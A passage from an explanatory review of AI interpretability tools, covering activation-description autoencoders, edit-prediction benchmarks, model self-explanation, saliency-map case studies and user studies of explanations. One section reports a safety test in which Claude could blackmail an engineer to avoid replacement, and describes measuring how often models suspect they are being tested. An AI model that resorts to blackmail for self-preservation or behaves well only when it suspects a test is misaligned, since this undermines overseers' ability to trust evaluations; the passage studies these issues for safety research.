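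In another case, a user asked about the goals that video streamers set, without naming a channel, and Gemma looked up "xqc", a channel name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions mentioned many famous streamers. The predictor attributed the choice to xqc's fame and wrongly predicted that changing the default would have no effect. Without the descriptions, it had leaned towards the correct prediction.

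On balance, the autoencoder made Opus more likely to predict that an edit wouldn't matter. This lowered Opus's accuracy on true claims from 73% to 63% and raised it on false ones from 74% to 81%. The set contained slightly more true claims than false ones, so overall accuracy fell by about two points.

The researchers examined the autoencoder's output for 479 claims in which the edit did change the behaviour, to see what was missing. An explicit statement that the edited feature caused the behaviour appeared for only 3 of these claims (0.6%), and in only 0.02% of the individual descriptions that the predictor read. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but they added almost nothing to what the predictor could get from the transcript. The output usually mentioned both the feature and the behaviour, but not the connection between them.

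The researchers also use this to explain why the same tools succeed in auditing games and on some of the planted behaviours in AuditBench. Narrow training leaves a trace in the activations, so an auditor looking for a secret word can pick out the active concept that the prompt doesn't contain. In the randomNum case, no concept stands out in this way. The names "max" and "min" appear in the prompt, and the auditor needs to learn that they caused the mistake.

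The explanation fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it yet. One test would be to plant a behaviour triggered by an ordinary word in the prompt. It is unclear whether the connection is absent from the activations or present but undetected. If it is in the model's parameters instead, no description of the activations will reveal it.

### How far the negative result reaches

The predictor could read the target model's internals but not change them, because editing the prompt would reveal the answer and changing the activations would come close to doing so. This rules out some of the more informative experiments. Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) ran experiments of this kind in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, giving two models a moral dilemma with and without a suggestion that its author was in the wrong. They held the model's response fixed and trained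 a small module to edit the activations under one prompt until the next-word probabilities matched those under the other. Many of the most important edits were at line breaks, indents and punctuation. As a check, they swapped activations at those places and in the question itself in the original model. These activations carried a substantial part of the suggestion's influence.

Nobody knows the highest score a predictor could reach in CHIVE without running the edits. Some effects may be unpredictable from anything in the transcript or the activations, so 0.81 could be close to the limit or far from it. Researchers can still rank tools by comparing them with the transcript alone, but this comparison can't show whether there was much left for a tool to add.

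A person with access to the model could also run the edit directly, since renaming two parameters takes less work than consulting an activation oracle about them. The researchers accept this and describe the test as a stand-in for questions that no edit can settle, such as whether an unspoken suspicion of being tested affected an answer. They regard failure on the easier questions as a bad sign for the harder ones.

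That seems a fair warning to anyone who wants to treat a description of activations as an account of causes. It is weaker evidence about tools used to find things that never appear in the text, because every cause in CHIVE is something in the prompt that an edit can remove. This gives a careful reader of the transcript the best possible chance of finding the cause and leaves the least for a tool to add.

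### Can a model predict itself better than another model can?

CHIVE's experiments can also serve as training data. The target model sees its own conversation, followed by a claim about an edit, and learns to answer yes or no. *Would this change your answer?* reports training Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 such claims and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Both models improved greatly on new claims, including some about conversations from a different source, and scored within 0.03 of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts.

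The models also improved on a task they weren't trained on. In this task, a user describes a personal conflict and gives an opinion about who is at fault. The model then has to judge whether removing that opinion would change its verdict. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 9% of those where it hadn't, compared with 67% and 12% for Opus. The larger model improved less, going from never answering yes to answering yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

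Better predictions don't show that a model is looking inward, because it may have learned from the training examples how models like it behave, as an outside model could. The usual test is to train a second model on the same data about the first. If the first has some private access to its own workings, it should predict its own behaviour better than the second does. CHIVE ran this test with Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with each model in turn as the outsider, using about 24,000 examples each time. In both cases, the outsider did as well as the model itself.

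According to the same paper, earlier results conflict. In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested GPT-4o and a large Llama model on judging the effect of a hint and found no advantage for self-prediction. Li and colleagues, in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2026), did find an advantage on that kind of task. They used the same two small models as the CHIVE test, so the choice of models can't explain why their result differs from CHIVE's.

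The CHIVE paper suggests that the advantage may be fragile, or may appear only after a model has learned the general pattern of its own behaviour. A model can learn that pattern quickly when there is a single type of hint, but 24,000 examples may not be enough when there are thousands of unrelated oddities. More training data would help separate these possibilities, because under the second the model should eventually outperform the outsider. For now, the evidence for private access comes from a narrow task, and the broader test gives no reason to trust a model's account of itself over that of an equally well-trained observer.

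Training a model to explain itself may also change the behaviour it is learning to explain. In a preliminary experiment, a training penalty kept Qwen3-8B's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged. The penalty did not improve the model's self-predictions, but this method could let a developer add self-prediction to a finished model without changing its other behaviour.

### Explanations in the model's own words

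A yes-or-no prediction about an edit requires somebody else to propose the edit. An explanation in words could identify a cause that nobody had thought of, but it is easier to get wrong. When asked to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, Qwen3-8B chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, citing the show's popularity in its written reasoning. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in 4 of 30 responses.

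A model's written reasoning may also omit a cause of its answer. In Im and colleagues' study, the suggestion that the author was in the wrong lowered one model's accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% and the other's from 72.3% to 62.5%. A search of 500 responses from each model found at least 4 from the first and 113 from the second that acknowledged the suggestion. These counts don't give a rate of unfaithful reasoning, because reasoning that the suggestion didn't affect can be faithful without mentioning it. But Im and colleagues also found that the suggestion changed how the models framed a situation even when they didn't mention it.

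After training on CHIVE's written explanations, the larger Qwen model correctly identified whether a hint had caused its answer 68% of the time, up from 59%, while the smaller one did not improve. Opus scored 64% on the larger model's answers. On the personal conflicts, it blamed the user's opinion every time, which was correct in exactly half of the cases. These explanations seemed candid about outside influence but gave no information about when it had occurred.

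The stricter test was whether a self-explanation helped another model predict the effects of edits. Before training, the explanations helped none of five predictors. After training, they helped the weaker predictors but misled the stronger ones, which had already been predicting well from the transcript alone. The trained models had learned to propose specific edits confidently, but the edits were often wrong.

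Results from hints may therefore be too favourable. The CHIVE paper cites a method by Hase and Potts (2026) that gained 35 points with planted hints but only 2 on more general questions. Mayne and colleagues, however, concluded in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) that self-explanations do help people or models predict behaviour. They studied classifications of tabular inputs, much like the loan form, with only a few columns that an explanation could cite. A long conversation contains many more possible causes, and the one that matters may be as easy to overlook as a show's place on a list.

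## Evidence from use and from studies with people

Researchers have used explanation methods to find faults in working models. In the more convincing cases, they also edited the input that the explanation pointed to and checked that the output changed.

### A source tag on pictures of horses

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard benchmark of 9,963 photographs. One was a neural network, and the other was an older type of classifier based on Fisher vectors, which summarise the small patches of an image statistically. The two were almost equally good at recognising horses, with average precision of 81.6% for the network and 80.5% for the older classifier.

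Researchers used layer-wise relevance propagation to explain how a neural network and a Fisher vector classifier each classified a picture of a horse. The method divides a model's output among the pixels by working backward through the model one layer at a time. The network's largest shares went to the horse and its rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's went to the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag, and nobody had noticed in almost a decade of using the benchmark.

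Editing the pictures confirmed that the tag mattered. Removing the tag from a horse picture stopped the Fisher vector classifier from recognising the horse but hardly changed the network's output. Adding the tag to a picture of a sports car made the classifier label the car a horse. The tag can't account for the classifier's whole score, since four-fifths of the horse pictures don't have one. Many of those come from riding competitions, and the classifier relied on the hurdles.

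Inspecting maps one by one is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also grouped similar maps automatically. This revealed a fault in the neural network that they had missed when checking maps for all 20 categories by hand. The network needs square pictures, so the software had padded the edges of those that weren't square. For aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue, and the network had learned to use it as a clue. Padding the pictures differently strongly affected its output.

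The evidence is weaker for a third model, which played the video game Breakout. As training went on, relevance propagation gave more and more weight to the tunnels that the model dug through the wall of bricks, while a gradient map gave them none. Lapuschkin and colleagues considered the relevance map better, partly because it matched the strategy they could see in the game. That match makes the map plausible, but a better test of whether it is faithful would be to cover the tunnel in some frames and check whether the model chose a different move.

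### Markers on chest X-rays

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several research groups reported networks that could detect the disease in chest X-rays. Many had taken their positive and negative examples from different sources, so anything that distinguished the sources also predicted the diagnosis. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks in the same way, with negative examples from a collection of 112,120 X-rays from one American hospital and 408 positive examples from scientific publications and websites.

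The networks did well on new X-rays from the same sources but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals in and around Valencia, Spain. Simpler models had the same problem, and the original networks still had it when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

The researchers knew all of this before they looked at any explanations, which then helped to identify what the networks were using instead of the disease. DeGrave and colleagues used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baselines, in this case X-rays of people without COVID-19. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but often also the image edges, the shoulders, and the letters that mark a patient's left or right side. The style of these letters differed between the sources.

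The researchers then swapped the letters between a positive and a negative X-ray. The predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the positive image and rose by 13.85 for the negative one, which multiplies the negative image's odds by about a million. For comparison, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that none of these patches lowered the positive image's score as much as the letters did, and that only four raised the negative image's score more. Moving the shoulders to the top of a negative image, where they tended to appear in positive ones, also raised its score far more than moving most random patches did.

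These are large effects, but the letter swap they report in detail involves a single pair of images. It shows that the letters can change a prediction, but not how much the networks' overall accuracy depends on them. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of the performance came from real signs of disease, because half of it disappeared at other hospitals and some of the rest may have come from shortcuts that work in both places, such as recognising a patient's sex. They showed that networks can recognise sex at both sets of hospitals, but not how much the COVID-19 networks relied on it, so the conclusion is plausible but not established.

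Testing a model at other hospitals won't reveal a shortcut that also works there, because performance won't drop. A map of important regions may not reveal it either, if the shortcut is a property of the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* tested whether either of two such properties, sharpness and contrast, could distinguish positive from negative X-rays. Both could in COVIDx, a public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but neither could in three datasets curated by medical professionals. This method examines the data instead of a model, so it can find a possible shortcut before anyone trains a network.

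### Criteria for joining a clinical trial

Liu, Rizzo and colleagues, in *Evaluating eligibility criteria of oncology trials using real-world data and AI*, used Shapley values to study eligibility criteria, the rules that decide which patients can join a cancer trial. Their system, Trial Pathfinder, imitates a completed trial using health records. According to *Content Summaries of Selected Best Papers for the IMIA Yearbook 2022*, the records covered 61,094 people with advanced lung cancer. The features were the criteria, and the output was the hazard ratio, which compares the death rates of treated and untreated patients. A ratio below 1 favours the treatment.

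Many common criteria, including some based on laboratory tests, had values near zero. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that relaxing the criteria doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05. If that is right, the trials excluded many people who might have benefited.

Liu and colleagues read Shapley values near zero as "no effect". Bilodeau and colleagues object to this reading because a feature with an attribution of zero can still change the output. A value can also be small because several criteria exclude the same patients. Suppose ten criteria all exclude the same frail patients, and the hazard ratio is 0.80 if at least one of them applies and 0.90 if none does. Each criterion has a Shapley value of only −0.01. Dropping any one of them leaves the ratio unchanged, but dropping all ten raises it by 0.10.

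This objection applies less to Liu and colleagues' main result, because they recalculated the hazard ratio with the relaxed criteria. That calculation directly tests all the changes together, so it would reveal a joint effect like the one in the example. It doesn't show that each criterion with a value near zero is harmless in every combination.

Neither calculation shows what would happen in a new trial. *Evaluating generalizability of oncology trial results to real-world patients* suggests that doctors may choose patients with a better outlook for trials, whatever the formal criteria are. If so, relaxing those criteria might change who takes part less than expected from the health records.

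### Claude's replies in the wrong language

Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used natural language autoencoders to investigate why early versions sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The descriptions of the model's activations suggested that it had taken the user for a non-native English speaker.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched the descriptions from five such conversations for the names of languages. The language of the reply appeared well before the model began to use it, while other foreign languages hardly appeared. In the Russian example, the prompt's mention of vodka does not seem to explain the reply. "Russian" appeared in the descriptions before the word "vodka" did, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

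The researchers suspected that some training examples had a prompt translated into English and a reply left in the original language, and they found such examples when they looked. This is good support for the explanation because the autoencoder had no part in producing the training data. Removing the examples and retraining the model would test more directly whether they caused the behaviour.

In another case, the researchers gave Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model answered 491 without mentioning the conflict. The autoencoder's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before using the calculator. The researchers checked this with an attribution graph, which estimates how a model's internal features affect one another and the output. In the graph, a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while the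 model was still reading the problem, and it influenced the answer more than the calculator's result did.

### Signs that Claude suspected a test

A more consequential use of autoencoders is to estimate how often a model suspects it is being tested. If a model behaves well only because it suspects a test, its behaviour during testing is a poor guide to what it will do afterwards. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, Claude could blackmail an engineer to avoid being replaced. It chose not to, and its written reasoning didn't mention a test, but the autoencoder's description of its activations included the phrase "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

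To measure this more systematically, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each conversation and had a language model read the description of the activation at each token. They counted a conversation as showing awareness of a test if any of its 50 descriptions did. Two of the researchers also graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the language model on 97% of them.

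Using this method, Anthropic arrived at 26% for the programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 16% for a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while coding, and under 1% for ordinary use by people who had agreed to let the company train on their conversations.

Because one description out of 50 is enough for a conversation to be counted, even a low error rate could produce a high figure. If each description had an independent 0.6% chance of being wrongly counted, about 26% of conversations would be counted with no real suspicion in any of them. But the same error rate should produce a similar figure for ordinary use, and it didn't, so any errors would have to be more common on test problems. This could happen if a description is based on recognising a benchmark's format, and some descriptions did mention SWE-bench by name.

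Transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, are a closer comparison for programming tasks than ordinary chats are. Two of 50 counted as showing awareness, and both were conversations about designing tests. Programming alone is therefore unlikely to explain the difference, although 50 transcripts is a small sample.

There is no independent way to check what Claude believed. The measure fell when the researchers made the test prompts more realistic, but this can't establish that 26% is correct, or that the model would have behaved differently if it hadn't suspected a test.

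### Could someone have guessed the causes?

Anthropic recommends autoencoders mainly as a source of hypotheses to check by other means. In August 2026, *Would this change your answer?* questioned whether the published cases support even this use. The researchers described the behaviour in four of the cases without giving the cause, then asked two older Claude models, whose training had finished before the autoencoder paper came out, for their five best guesses at the cause. Another Claude model judged whether a guess matched the published cause. The table shows how many of ten attempts succeeded.

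| Behaviour | Published cause | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in the wrong language | Translated prompts paired with untranslated replies in training | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignoring a wrong calculator result | The model had already worked out the answer | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Completing a rhyming couplet | The model had planned the rhyme in advance | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
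| Repeating a wrong answer after reasoning to the right one | The model had memorised a wrong answer in training | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

An auditor could therefore have shortlisted the right cause in every case without reading any activations. The researchers add that an auditor would start with some hypotheses anyway, such as that a model suspects it is being tested.

The test probably makes guessing look somewhat easier than it would have been at the time. The people who wrote the descriptions knew the causes and may have included details that hinted at them. The rhyming case also repeats an earlier finding about Claude Haiku 3.5, so the models could have learned about that finding in training, even though the autoencoder paper was too recent to have been in their training data.

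A correct guess is also only one item on a list of possible explanations. In the language case, the descriptions gave some reason to prefer one explanation, because they named the language of the reply before the model had used it. But when the same researchers used their set of prompt edits to test whether autoencoders help to choose between possible causes of ordinary behaviour, they found no benefit. They accept that the tools can be useful in other ways, such as scanning many conversations for anything unusual.

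### The cases nobody publishes

Published cases don't show how often a method works. Suppose a hundred teams examine saliency maps of their models, and five find a serious fault and write about it. Readers would see the same five successes whether the other 95 models were sound or half of them had faults that the maps missed. A team that follows a misleading map for a week and finds nothing has little reason to publish.

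The cases also rarely compare explanation with other ways of finding faults. The horse classifier is a strong case for explanation because the benchmark's accuracy scores had not revealed the problem for years. For the X-ray networks, however, a test at other hospitals had already shown that something was wrong. To find out what an explanation adds, researchers need to give it to some people and not to others, and count the failures as well as the successes.

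### Predicting the model and noticing its mistakes

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, 2021) reports a series of preregistered experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York City apartments with help from a model. The models used either two features or eight but gave essentially the same predictions. Participants saw either how the model calculated its prediction or only the result.

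People who could see the workings of the two-feature model were better at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its advice more closely, and people who saw a model's workings were worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes. The researchers think the extra information overloaded them.

The models in this study were simple weighted sums, so participants saw the actual calculation and not a post-hoc approximation. An unfaithful explanation therefore can't account for their failure to notice mistakes. The result also shows that being able to predict a model's output, the standard behind counterfactual simulatability, doesn't guarantee that a person can tell when the output is wrong.

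Post-hoc methods don't reliably help people predict a model's output. In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested five kinds of explanation, including LIME, in *Evaluating Explainable AI*. Participants learned about a classifier from examples and then predicted its output on new or altered inputs, with and without explanations. The study found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped with tables of data, and explanations based on similar examples helped people predict the effects of changes to an input. Participants' ratings of the explanations didn't indicate which ones had helped them, so asking users whether they like an explanation is a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them predict the model's output.

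### Finding an unknown cue

An early experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, in the paper that introduced LIME, was more encouraging. They deliberately trained a bad classifier to distinguish wolves from huskies, using pictures with snow behind the wolves but not the huskies. They showed the classifier's predictions on ten pictures to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course, and then showed the same students LIME's explanations.

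| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The improvement is large, but the study had no control group that looked at the pictures a second time without explanations. Some students might have thought of snow without them, as 12 already had. Snow is also easy to recognise once a map highlights it.

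In 2022, Julius Adebayo and colleagues studied harder cases in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They added artificial cues to images, trained models that demonstrably relied on those cues, and tested whether explanations would reveal the cue to a user who didn't know what to look for. The explanations included attribution maps, methods that measure a model's use of named concepts, and methods that find influential training examples.

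None of the three kinds of method was effective when the cue was unknown, and they did especially badly with cues that are hard to see, such as a blurred background. A map may highlight a blurred background without showing that the blur is what matters. Attribution maps also sometimes suggested that a model relied on a cue when it didn't. A developer who trusted such a map could waste time trying to fix a problem the model didn't have.

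This helps explain why the source tag is such a successful case. The tag was small, appeared in a fixed position and had nothing to do with horses, so anyone who saw the map could tell what was wrong and which edit to try. The X-ray markers were similar. The study by Adebayo and colleagues suggests that people would be much less likely to notice a fault such as a difference in image sharpness.

### Relying on the model too much

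An explanation should help people accept a model's good advice and reject its bad advice. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021). Participants judged whether reviews were positive or negative, or answered questions from a law-school admission test, with help from an AI that was about as accurate as they were. The AI's advice improved their accuracy, but adding explanations did not improve it further. The explanations made people more likely to accept the advice whether it was right or wrong.

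Larger reviews have broadly similar findings. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues, found that people working with an AI did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone, and that explanations made no significant difference. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?*, a 2025 meta-analysis of 90 studies by Zahra Atf and Peter Lewis, found that people tend to trust an AI somewhat more when it is more explainable. More trust is an improvement only if it is warranted, and the correlation doesn't show whether people became better at judging when it is.

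Explanations can reduce over-reliance when they save people effort in checking the AI's answer. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues reported five experiments in which 731 participants solved mazes with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. When a maze was hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easier to check, participants were less likely to accept a wrong answer. The explanation made little difference on easy mazes, where checking was already easy.
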